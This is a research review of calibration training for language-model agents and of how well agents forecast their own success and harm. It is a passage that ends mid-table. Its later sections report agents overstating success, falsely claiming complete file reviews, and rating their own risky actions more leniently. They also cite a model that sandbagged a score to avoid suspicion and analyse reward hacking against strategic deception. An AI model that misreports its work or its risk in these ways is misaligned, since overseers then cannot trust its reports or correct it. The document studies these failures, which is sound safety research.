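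A lower ECE after outcome-only training is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to judge its own work. Suppose the migration agent always reports a 5% risk of data loss, and training raises its success rate on practice databases to 95%. Its estimates become perfectly calibrated on those databases. But it will still report 5% at a company with untested backups, where a fifth of migrations lose data.

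### Paying for calibration

Damani and colleagues then also scored the model's stated confidence. In their method, RLCR, the model reasons, answers, analyses its own uncertainty and states a confidence, and its reward is success plus the Brier score. As shown earlier, the model does best under this reward by reporting the true probability, and it gains nothing by failing deliberately.

They compared RLCR with several ways of getting a confidence score from the outcome-only model. One trained a second language model to predict whether the first one's answer was right. Another used a probe of the first model's activations. A third averaged the probabilities that the first model had assigned to the words of its answer. The table gives the results for training on HotpotQA, with the other six collections averaged.

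| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Outcome-only training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Outcome-only, second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Outcome-only, probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Outcome-only, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
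| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly removed the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. A second model trained on the same outcomes was nearly as well calibrated, so much of the gain comes from training on scored outcomes rather than from RLCR specifically. RLCR had a clearer advantage on unfamiliar questions, where it separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the second model.

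The advantage was smaller when the researchers trained on mathematics. RLCR and the second model both had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics tests, and the second model ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR caught up when the researchers first trained the model on 500 analyses of uncertainty written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. But its accuracy on other subjects then fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

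RLCR also makes the model write about its uncertainty before giving a number, and this writing alone might explain the improvement. Damani and colleagues tested this by turning the written analysis on and off at test time. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09, compared with 0.37 for the outcome-only model. Adding the analysis to the outcome-only model lowered its ECE only to 0.34.

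On unfamiliar questions, an ECE of 0.21 is still a large error. It corresponds to an average confidence of about 77% in answers that are right 56% of the time. When the model gave several incompatible answers to one of these questions, its confidences in them often added up to more than 100%.

### Thresholds set by the user

Wu and colleagues started from the guessing problem and arrived at the same reward. They wanted behavioural calibration, their term for a model answering only when its chance of being right exceeds a threshold *t* that the user sets. In their first design, the prompt included *t*, and the reward worked like the bets that Tan and colleagues used to build proper scores. Answering raised the expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeded *t*. Wu and colleagues varied *t* at random so the model would learn to respond to it.

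The trained model's refusals hardly depended on the threshold in the prompt, and it refused too often even at *t* = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty. Larger models respond better to stated thresholds, though still not well. Kalai and colleagues gave similar instructions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, without special training, and all four declined more often as the penalty for errors rose. But when the penalty was 3 or 9 points per error, they scored below zero, which is worse than declining every question.

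In the design that worked, the model states a confidence and a separate rule then compares it with the threshold. Averaged over all thresholds between 0 and 1, the reward is success plus the Brier score. Training with this averaged reward gave a calibration error of 0.03 on AIME 2024, compared with 0.22 after outcome-only training, and slightly higher accuracy, at 76%.

The improvement carried over only partly to a new subject. On SimpleQA, which is unrelated to mathematics, the trained model got about 6% of questions right, no better than before training. Its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46, so its average confidence was still roughly 50%. Its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70. Wu and colleagues describe calibration as a transferable skill, but their results and those for RLCR suggest that the ability to rank answers by how likely they are to be right transfers better than the overall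 level of confidence. That would make sense if a model learns both which signs suggest an answer is wrong and how often it succeeds on the training questions. The signs may be useful on other subjects, but the learned success rate is too high for harder questions.

Their experiments also show that outcome-only training can produce a good estimate that is not reflected in the model's stated confidence. The algorithm they used, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward an answer will earn. When the reward is for correctness, this prediction estimates the chance of success. On a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, the critic's estimates had a calibration error of 0.06, while the stated confidence of the outcome-only model had an error of 0.56. However, the critic transferred badly to SimpleQA, where its error was 0.67.

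### How an algorithm can spoil a proper score

The step that Tan and colleagues switched off, dividing rewards by their spread, is part of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes answers with positive results more likely. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, showed that the division makes a model overconfident.

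Suppose a model forecasts an event with a true probability of 70%. Half the forecasts in its group are 70% and half are 90%, and the reward is the negative Brier score. If the event happens, the two forecasts receive −0.09 and −0.01, so the 90% forecast is 0.04 above the group average. If it doesn't happen, they receive −0.49 and −0.81, and the 90% forecast is 0.16 below average. Weighted by the true probabilities, the exaggerated forecast scores 0.02 below the group average.

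The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.04 in the first case and 0.16 in the second. Dividing by it turns the small gain and the large loss into +1 and −1.

| Update for the 90% forecast | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before dividing | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| After dividing | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

After the division, the result depends only on how often the exaggerated forecast scores better, not on the size of the penalty. Since the event usually happens, training now favours 90% over the true 70%. It then favours 95% over 90%, and so on up to the highest figure the model can report. For an event with a probability below one half, training favours lower figures, so a 30% risk of data loss would drift toward zero. The plain-distance reward favours the same extreme reports, but here they result from a proper score.

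The distortion is weaker when a group contains many different forecasts, and it depends on where they lie. If they cover the whole scale evenly, rewards vary about as much whether or not the event happens, and the division does little harm. As training concentrates the forecasts near a true probability of 70%, rewards vary more when the event does not happen, so the division shrinks the penalties for overconfidence more than the gains. The forecasts then rise, which increases the imbalance and pushes them higher still.

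Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on simulated events whose true probabilities they knew. GRPO drove the forecasts to 1% for every category of event with a true probability below 50%, and to 99% for every category above it. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict, for real biology experiments, whether reducing one gene's activity would strongly affect a pattern of activity in other genes. Both tests used the logarithmic score as the reward, but their analysis of the Brier score shows the same bias.

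| Algorithm | ECE, simulated events | ECE, gene experiments | AUROC, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) compares each reward with the average of the others in the group, and PPO compares it with the critic's prediction. Neither divides by the spread of the group's rewards, and both produced well-calibrated forecasts. Removing the division from GRPO improved calibration as much as switching algorithms did. A developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed GRPO's poor calibration, because all four methods put about the same share of events on the right side of 50%.

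In these tests, every forecast in a group was scored against the same outcome. When a model forecasts its own success, several attempts at one task can end differently, so the size of the distortion may differ. Still, omitting the division had no downside in these results.

### Forecasting the end of a long task

Someone supervising an agent may want to know partway through a task whether it will succeed. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to state its probability of success alongside every action. After each attempt, training scored the confidence stated at each step against the final outcome, mostly with versions of the Brier score. The update used group averages but did not divide by the spread.

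In the main experiment, the agent had six attempts at each task in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Over all steps, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 across four versions of the reward, while the agent's success rate stayed at about 20%. A control that rewarded only success and the correct format left the ECE at 0.43, so the improvement came from scoring the agent's stated confidence.

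Most of the improvement, though, came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, while the untrained agent's average confidence was 48%. A forecaster that reported 5.7% at every step would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The four trained agents had Brier scores between 0.044 and 0.054, so the worst only matched that forecaster and the best did modestly better. The reward may also explain part of the remaining error. One version added a small bonus, 0.4*c*(1 − *c*), to keep confidence *c* away from 0 and 100%. With this bonus, the best report for a true chance of 5.7% is about 18%, and that version ended with an ECE of 0.115.

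Episode length also makes an agent's foresight look better than it is. About 20% of attempts succeeded, but they supplied only 5.7% of the steps because failed attempts ran about four times as long. Late steps therefore come mostly from failures. Across all steps, a rule that ignores the task and rates early steps as more likely to lead to success than late ones matched or beat every trained agent's AUROC. Within the first three steps, the same rule was no better than chance, so Hathidara treated those steps as a fairer test. On those steps, the agents' AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

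Even this gain may have come from the agent learning which tasks it tends to fail, or from it learning to recognize when a particular attempt is going badly. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task isolates the second ability. In that comparison, the AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after, with no reliable improvement. Hathidara had chosen this as the main measure in advance, and none of the four versions met the criterion.

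The agent did learn to recognize hard tasks sooner. In a check on 64 tasks, the untrained agent's most likely first report was always exactly 50%. After training, even the first report was somewhat predictive of success, with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.70. The training signal helps explain this, because when all six attempts at a task fail, nothing distinguishes a better attempt from a worse one, and the score pushes confidence down at every step of all six. A migration agent with the same training might learn that databases with untested backups tend to lose records, yet not notice that its last command had damaged one.

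However, such training can improve recognition of bad attempts. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the AUROC for attempts at the same task rose by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the whole episode. Each online result comes from a single training run, so the difference between the two environments may not be stable.

In ALFWorld, the trained confidence was partly useful to a supervisor. Among the tenth of early steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% belonged to successful attempts, up from 49%. But attempting only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence gave a success rate of about 35%, no better than before training. The very highest confidences were also too high, so a supervisor would have to treat a range of high values alike.

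In separate runs on recorded episodes from WebShop, a simulated online store, six reward formulas gave similar AUROCs, between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 for the task reward alone. One of the six was the plain-distance reward, and AUROC can't show whether that reward pushed the reports toward 0% and 100%.

### From test questions to an agent's own work

Leng, Damani, Wu, Bereket and Hathidara trained models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current systems have. A larger model may have more information about its own chances of success, which would make a proper score more effective. It may also be better at finding reports that earn more reward than truthful ones. Hathidara's single run with a 14-billion-parameter agent improved the AUROC by 0.03, too little to show a trend with size.

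Most of these methods also need an outcome that a program can check, such as a number to compare with an answer key or success in a game. The migration agent's work is harder to score because a missing record may not be discovered until months later. Leng and colleagues' remedies don't need known correct answers, but they calibrate confidence to a reward model's score for the answer.

Finally, the agent could continue during training whatever confidence it stated, so it had none of the incentive that an approval rule creates to overstate its chances of success. Hathidara calculated afterwards how well a supervisor could have used the reports.

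## How accurate are present agents' forecasts of their own success and risk?

The training experiments used small models, but some of the strongest commercial models at the start of 2026 were overconfident too. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 programming tasks to GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They drew the tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which an agent has to change a real software project so that hidden tests pass.

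A second agent, built on the same model as the one doing the work, made the forecasts. It could read files but not change them. Before the work, it saw only the task and the project. During the work, it saw the record of the run so far, and afterwards it saw the finished change. In another condition, the researchers told it to look for bugs in the finished change before estimating. The table shows the average forecasts, with the AUROC in brackets.

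| Model | Actual success | Forecast before | Forecast after | After a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

All of these sets of forecasts had worse Brier scores than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. The best score was 0.26, for Claude's forecasts after a search for bugs, and the worst was 0.77, for Gemini's forecasts before the work. A company that accepted every change rated at 70% or more after an ordinary review would have let through 72% of the failed changes.

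For all three models, forecasts made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than ordinary forecasts made after it, even though the forecaster had less information. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible-looking change raises the forecaster's confidence. On one task, the forecaster first gave a 45% chance of success because the work depended on the exact name of a browser setting, which it didn't have. After seeing a plausible-looking change, it raised its forecast to 82%, but the change failed.

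Confidence fell during the work, but the drop was a poor predictor of the outcome. Claude's average forecast of success dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, 10 points below its actual success rate. It fell slightly further in runs that succeeded (46 points) than in runs that failed (38 points), so a supervisor who stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped good and bad ones alike. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point.

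Asking another company's model for a forecast would not have helped much either. Before starting work, all three models made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks, and that prediction was right in only 13% of those cases.

### What a search for bugs changes

Asking for bugs lowered the average forecast by 12 to 15 points and cut the share of failed changes rated at 70% or more from 72% to 45%. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

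The forecaster may have found real faults and lowered its estimates mainly for the changes that had them, or it may have lowered all its estimates regardless. Lowering them all improves calibration when most attempts fail, but it doesn't help identify which ones will fail. GPT seems to have done this, since its forecasts fell by 12 points on failed changes and 11 points on successful ones, and the AUROC did not improve. A standard statistical correction, fitted to known outcomes, reduced the calibration error of GPT's ordinary forecasts to 0.01, compared with 0.30 after the search for bugs. Because those forecasts barely separated successes from failures, the correction probably moved most of them close to the overall success rate, much as the flat agent gave every migration a 20% risk.

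Gemini's forecasts fell by 18 points on failed changes and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. Their AUROCs rose, which suggests that the search for bugs turned up real information. But the difference between the drops on failed and successful changes was not statistically significant for either model (*p* = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude), so the evidence for better discrimination is only suggestive. One of the failed changes was meant to make a library catalogue return a new identifier. The ordinary reviewer saw a tidy one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%.

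### How much could faulty grading explain?

All of these gaps depend on the hidden tests, and many of those tests are faulty. In the review described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents working with a human researcher judged 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, and experienced engineers judged 34.1% broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose description called for one space but whose hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, puts the share of unsolvable tasks lower, at 15% to 24%.

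Tests that reject correct work make success look rarer than it is and forecasts look too optimistic. If 34.1% of Kaddour and colleagues' tasks were broken, each model's true success rate would be at most 34 points higher than the recorded one, and only if the agents solved every broken task and the tests rejected every solution. A 34-point difference would account for Claude's whole gap and all but 4 points of GPT's, but Gemini would still be 21 points too optimistic.

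Those assumptions are very generous, because agents that fail many sound tasks would also fail many broken ones. If GPT solved broken tasks as often as sound ones, and the tests rejected all its solutions to the broken ones, its true success rate would be 53% (35/0.659) and its forecast would be 20 points too high.

Even this probably overstates the effect. Some tasks are broken in the opposite way, with tests so shallow that incomplete work passes. This was the problem the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Agents can also pass many of the tasks that the engineers called broken. The best pass rate on the public tasks has since reached 80.3%, which requires passing at least two fifths of the broken ones. Some of those passes may not be genuine, since The Decoder reports that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

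Datacurve, which has a competing benchmark, estimated both kinds of grading error. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve ran ten model configurations on 30 of the tasks and had a language model judge the results. The hidden tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. If these are shares of correct and wrong solutions respectively, the errors would nearly cancel out in Kaddour and colleagues' sample, where most attempts failed, and true success rates would be about 39% for GPT, 20% for Gemini and 27% for Claude. If they are shares of all attempts, true success rates would be about 16 percentage points above the recorded ones.

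| Assumption about the hidden tests | GPT gap | Gemini gap | Claude gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are always right | 38 | 55 | 34 |
| They rejected a correct solution on every broken task | 4 | 21 | 0 |
| Agents solved broken tasks as often as sound ones, and the tests rejected all those solutions | 20 | 44 | 20 |
| They reject 24% of correct solutions and accept 8.5% of wrong ones | 34 | 57 | 34 |

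Grading errors also make discrimination harder to measure, because they count some correct solutions as failures and some incorrect ones as successes. But with error rates of 24% and 8.5%, a forecaster who knew exactly which of GPT's solutions were correct would still have an AUROC of about 0.85, so grading errors alone can't explain the agents' AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.64.

Software maintainers apply a stricter standard than automatic tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Nearly all the changes had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark. The maintainers' decisions were noisy, as they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had adopted. Even after METR adjusted for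 this noise, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' passing changes.

Some of the rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other code, while others were only badly written. If maintainers would also reject half of GPT's passing changes on SWE-bench Pro, its success rate would fall from 35% to about 18%, some 55 points below its forecast. However, Kaddour and colleagues asked how likely a change was to be correct, which is a lower standard than whether maintainers would accept it. The agents in METR's study also could not respond to a reviewer's comments, as a human developer would.

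METR found little sign of the opposite error, in which tests reject valid work. The maintainers found only one such case among 27 issues where agents' solutions had failed the tests. But OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that flawed tests remain in that benchmark too.

The agents therefore seem to overestimate their success, and the evidence is strongest for Gemini, but the size of the error depends heavily on what counts as success. If success means correct code, a reasonable cautious estimate is that GPT and Claude overestimate their success rates by around 20 percentage points.

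### Debates in which both sides expect to win

Overconfidence can also be measured without a grader. In a debate with one winner, the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%, whoever the judges prefer. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) held 60 debates among ten models from early 2025 or earlier, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. Each model privately stated its chance of winning after each of three speeches.

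The models' average estimate of their chance of winning was 72.9% after the opening speech, before either side had seen the other's case, and 83.3% by the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides' final estimates were 75% or more. Human college debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident, at 65% on average, but their estimates varied much more.

When a model debated an identical copy of itself, its average confidence that it would win rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the researchers told both copies, correctly, that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average started at 50.0% but still rose to 57.1% during the debate. Defending a motion is different from assessing software, but in both cases the model is judging work it has just produced.

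### Do agents act on their estimates?

An inflated estimate does more damage if it leads an agent to take on work it should refuse. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of nine contracts to write short programs. An accepted contract earned $1 if the program worked and cost $1 if it didn't. The researchers chose tasks so that a model had a 50% chance of solving each one. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only those it could solve would average 50 cents per contract offered. Models saw the result of each contract they accepted before deciding on the next.

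Every model's average forecast stayed above 50%, even after repeated failures. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and made almost no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to be more cautious, accepting only about half of the contracts, and made a profit. But it got no better at telling which tasks it could do, and it lowered its forecasts only a little.

The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, allowing for some risk aversion. They took on bad contracts mainly because they overestimated their chances of success. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning for the contracts so that models couldn't work out the solution before forecasting.

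Barkan and colleagues also asked ten models for a forecast after every step of longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified. All ten were overconfident, and those with reasoning switched on did no better than the others. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, whereas Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts fell in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different tasks and models. They also differed in who made the forecast, since the Sonnet models judged their own work in progress, while Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent forecast from a record of the work.

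A third experiment bears on whether stated confidence responds to stakes. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, either answer a question or decline. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost λ points, and declining scored zero. The prompt stated the penalty, which ranged from 0.1 to 100. As with the bets behind proper scoring rules, answering beats declining on average only when confidence exceeds a threshold, here λ/(1 + λ). The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, about 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

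The models' stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty for wrong answers. An honest forecaster's wouldn't either, because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. The models' mistake was to keep answering almost every question. On HLE, a collection of very hard questions, GPT-5-mini's average confidence was 67% when penalties were 10 or more, far below the threshold for answering. When the researchers applied the threshold to its stated confidence for it, its score, scaled for the size of the penalty, improved from −0.54 to −0.09. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

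These results are hard to reconcile with Barkan and colleagues' finding that decisions follow estimates. The difference may arise because their contracts had modest stakes and let models see their failures, while Wang and colleagues only described the penalty. The larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested declined more often as penalties rose, though not often enough. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) found an even larger gap between estimates and decisions in agents that received fabricated evidence about events nobody could predict. The agents' stated probabilities moved by 3 points and their decisions by 48. An agent can therefore estimate accurately and still not act sensibly.

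A penalty named in a prompt is also very different from a reward in training. A model that learned to state high confidence because training rewarded it might keep doing so regardless of the prompt. None of these studies changed a model's training reward, so they cannot show whether reward caused the overconfidence they measured.

### Results from later in 2026

Later studies of agents found similar problems. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tried three ways of asking agents for their confidence. All three gave figures above the actual success rate, though the figures were still useful for ranking. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) followed four models through runs of up to 50 steps. Stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number, and averaging over whole runs hid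 overconfidence that appeared late. Hathidara showed with a small model that scoring confidence reports during training can reduce such errors.

The exact gaps from early 2026 probably don't apply to newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, which appear in a later coding ranking reported by The Decoder. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Higher success rates alone can narrow the gap, as they did in Wu and colleagues' outcome-only training, so discrimination is a better measure for comparing generations of models.

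### Agents' ratings of harm

There is much less evidence on how well agents forecast harm than on how well they forecast success. The two differ because an agent can fail without doing any damage, or do damage while completing its task. The closest study, *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models judge their own actions more leniently. Ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, rated the risk or correctness of actions. In one version, a user presented the action in a new conversation. In another, the action appeared as something the model itself had just done, and the user then asked for a rating.

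Models tended to rate the same action as less risky when it appeared as their own. In a simulated company mailbox, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the disclosure was its own previous action. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. In one test with code, models were five times as likely to approve a change that followed malicious instructions hidden in the project if the change appeared as their own. The bias was strongest when the model had just produced the action. Merely telling a model that it had written something had little effect, and more reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias.

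The success forecasts in Kaddour and colleagues' study came from a separate agent, so they may have avoided much of this bias. An agent asked about work it has just done could be even more optimistic. For example, if the migration agent rates its own command, the engineer might get a more cautious answer by showing the command to the same model in a new conversation.

Comparing two ratings from one model can show that they disagree, but not how much harm would follow. Khullar and colleagues provide an independent standard by adding their own risk ratings to 200 computer-use scenarios, but the models had not chosen the actions in those scenarios.

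Other studies test whether agents notice danger, without asking them for a numerical estimate. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 328 risky situations with simulated tools. The models recognized more than 98% of the dangers when the researchers described them in general terms. They recognized 60% to 88% of the dangers when shown the record of an actual run. When they had to act in the same situations, they behaved safely only 5% to 26% of the time.

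The last figure would be higher in ordinary work, because the researchers built the test from runs in which agents had already done something risky. A language model also graded the actions and passed only those with the highest safety score. Even so, the difference between spotting a danger in a record and avoiding it suggests that an agent can have the information needed for a good risk estimate but not use it when acting.

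Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models in *AURA-Eval*, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most recent models in this evidence. They stopped recorded runs just before a dangerous step, asked each model for its next thought and action, and had other language models judge both. Leading models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases where the agent could safely do what the user asked, and in 27% to 40% of cases where it couldn't.

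Models generally acted more safely when their reasoning mentioned the risk. In the most common kind of unsafe action, the model missed the risk and carried out the request. But Llama-3.1-8B still acted unsafely about half the time after spelling out the likely consequences. Judgments of whether a model recognized a risk are less reliable than judgments of its actions. When the researchers checked a panel of judges against people, the panel and the people agreed on recognition only 68% of the time.

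Shang and colleagues also changed one feature of a situation at a time. When they removed the human check before an action took effect, 45 of 86 previously safe responses became unsafe. This is worrying for any company that plans to let agents work unsupervised, because an agent needs to be more careful when nobody will catch its mistakes. The researchers didn't ask the models to estimate the risk, so the result doesn't show what risk they would have stated.

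None of these studies compares an agent's stated probability of harm before acting with how often harm followed. Records of real damage could supply the outcomes for this comparison, but not the forecasts. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) uses reports from software projects to rate coding agents' failures on a five-point severity scale. It gives a 4 to severe but recoverable failures, such as an agent inventing a project history to hide its errors. That example is a false report about past work rather than a bad forecast.

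Checking these forecasts would also require a record of the risk each agent stated beforehand, including for the many runs in which nothing went wrong. Failure reports leave those runs out, so they can't show how often actions rated at 5% risk end in damage. For rare harms, the comparison would need many runs, because if the true risk is 1%, a thousand runs would produce only about ten harmful ones.

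## Is the optimism a mistake, reward hacking or deception?

When the migration agent reports a 5% risk of data loss instead of 20%, it may have misjudged the job, or it may know more about the risk than it reports. The cause affects when the error will recur. An agent that doesn't understand badly formatted columns will understate that risk to everyone, while one that wants approval may report accurately until approval depends on its answer.

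### Four explanations for one number

The simplest explanation is that the migration agent overlooked the bad column and 5% is its best estimate. Another is that training selected for low figures and confident wording because they accompanied reward, and the agent now produces them out of habit, without aiming at anything. A reward-seeking agent has some idea of what its grader (the person or program that scores its output) will reward, and it reports 5% because it expects that figure to score well. Under strategic deception, the agent wants something beyond the score, such as keeping its access to the database, and it reports 5% so that the engineer won't interfere.

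| Explanation | If the stakes change | If the audience changes | Internal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | The figure stays the same, unless higher stakes make the agent investigate more | Everyone gets the same figure | Agrees with the report, because the agent has no better estimate |
| Selection | The figure hardly moves | The figure may vary with the format of the request, but not with beliefs about what the grader rewards | May disagree, but the agent's reasoning makes no use of the difference |
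| Reward-seeking | The figure moves if the expected reward moves | The figure is low if the grader seems to like low risks, and accurate if the grader seems to reward accuracy | Disagrees when accuracy would cost reward, and may include reasoning about the grader |
| Strategic deception | A false figure becomes likelier as the agent's goal depends more on it, and less likely as getting caught becomes more costly | People who could block the goal get the false figure, and others may get the true one | Disagrees, and may include plans to hide the truth |

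These explanations can overlap. Training can lower the model's internal estimate along with its report, as in the strategic delusion that Evans and colleagues described, in which case selection makes the model ignorant of the actual risk. Reward-seeking can also serve another goal, and Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to, for example, avoid changes to its own training. The two behave alike while a grader is evaluating them. A model may also seek reward on coding tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary conversation, so the explanation for the same agent's optimism can differ from task to task.

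### Where reward hacking and deception overlap

Reward hacking concerns how an agent gets its reward, and deception concerns what its report makes someone believe, so either can occur alone. Tan and colleagues' models hacked their reward by failing on purpose and reporting almost no confidence, but those reports were accurate. In contrast, the migration agent would deceive the engineer and lose reward if it reported a 5% risk to keep its access to the database when the penalty for inaccuracy was larger than the reward for approval.

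Reward hacking and deception both apply when an agent gets its reward by a forbidden route and hides the fact. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's account of testing its Claude Mythos model. The model had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, and it deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This gave a false impression of lower performance, so deception doesn't always look like optimism. If the migration agent disables the test that counts the records and reports that all tests pass, it hacks the test and deceives the engineer. If it reports that it disabled the test, it has still hacked the test but hasn't deceived the engineer about it.

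An ordinary false claim of completion, such as "I reviewed every file", is harder to classify. It may be a form of reward hacking if training rewarded reports that looked finished. Whether it is also deceptive depends partly on the agent's purpose in making it. A record of the agent's actions can show that the claim contradicts information the agent had, but it rarely shows that purpose.

### Reports that the record contradicts

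A claim about finished work is already true or false when an agent makes it, whereas a reasonable forecast can still turn out wrong. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) used this difference to build a test called OverclaimBench, described in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave 12 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, five jobs that required reading a collection of files, such as auditing the security of a billing service and vetting mathematical proofs. Each collection fit in the model's context window, and the prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. Nobody put pressure on the agents or sabotaged their tools.

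The researchers counted a file as touched if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's record. By this lenient standard, 67.9% of the 1,140 runs left at least one file untouched. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention that it had missed anything. In total, 80.4% of the incomplete reviews misled the reader. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

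The false claims concealed real problems. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed more, 77%, but their readers knew that something remained to be checked. A false account of past work can also make a false forecast more believable. For example, an engineer will find a 5% risk estimate more believable after reading that the agent has checked every migration script.

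### Why the rates run from 55% to 0.1%

Studies of ordinary use give very different figures. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 work reports sampled from SWE-chat, a public collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026), at the research organization Transluce, looked for severe overselling in about 8,600 sessions, drawn partly from SWE-chat and partly from Transluce's own work. Zhang's summary gives a rate of around 2%, which matches the SWE-chat sessions alone. The rate across both collections is about 1%.

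| Study | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Reviews that claimed full coverage falsely or left a gap unmentioned | 55% of all runs |
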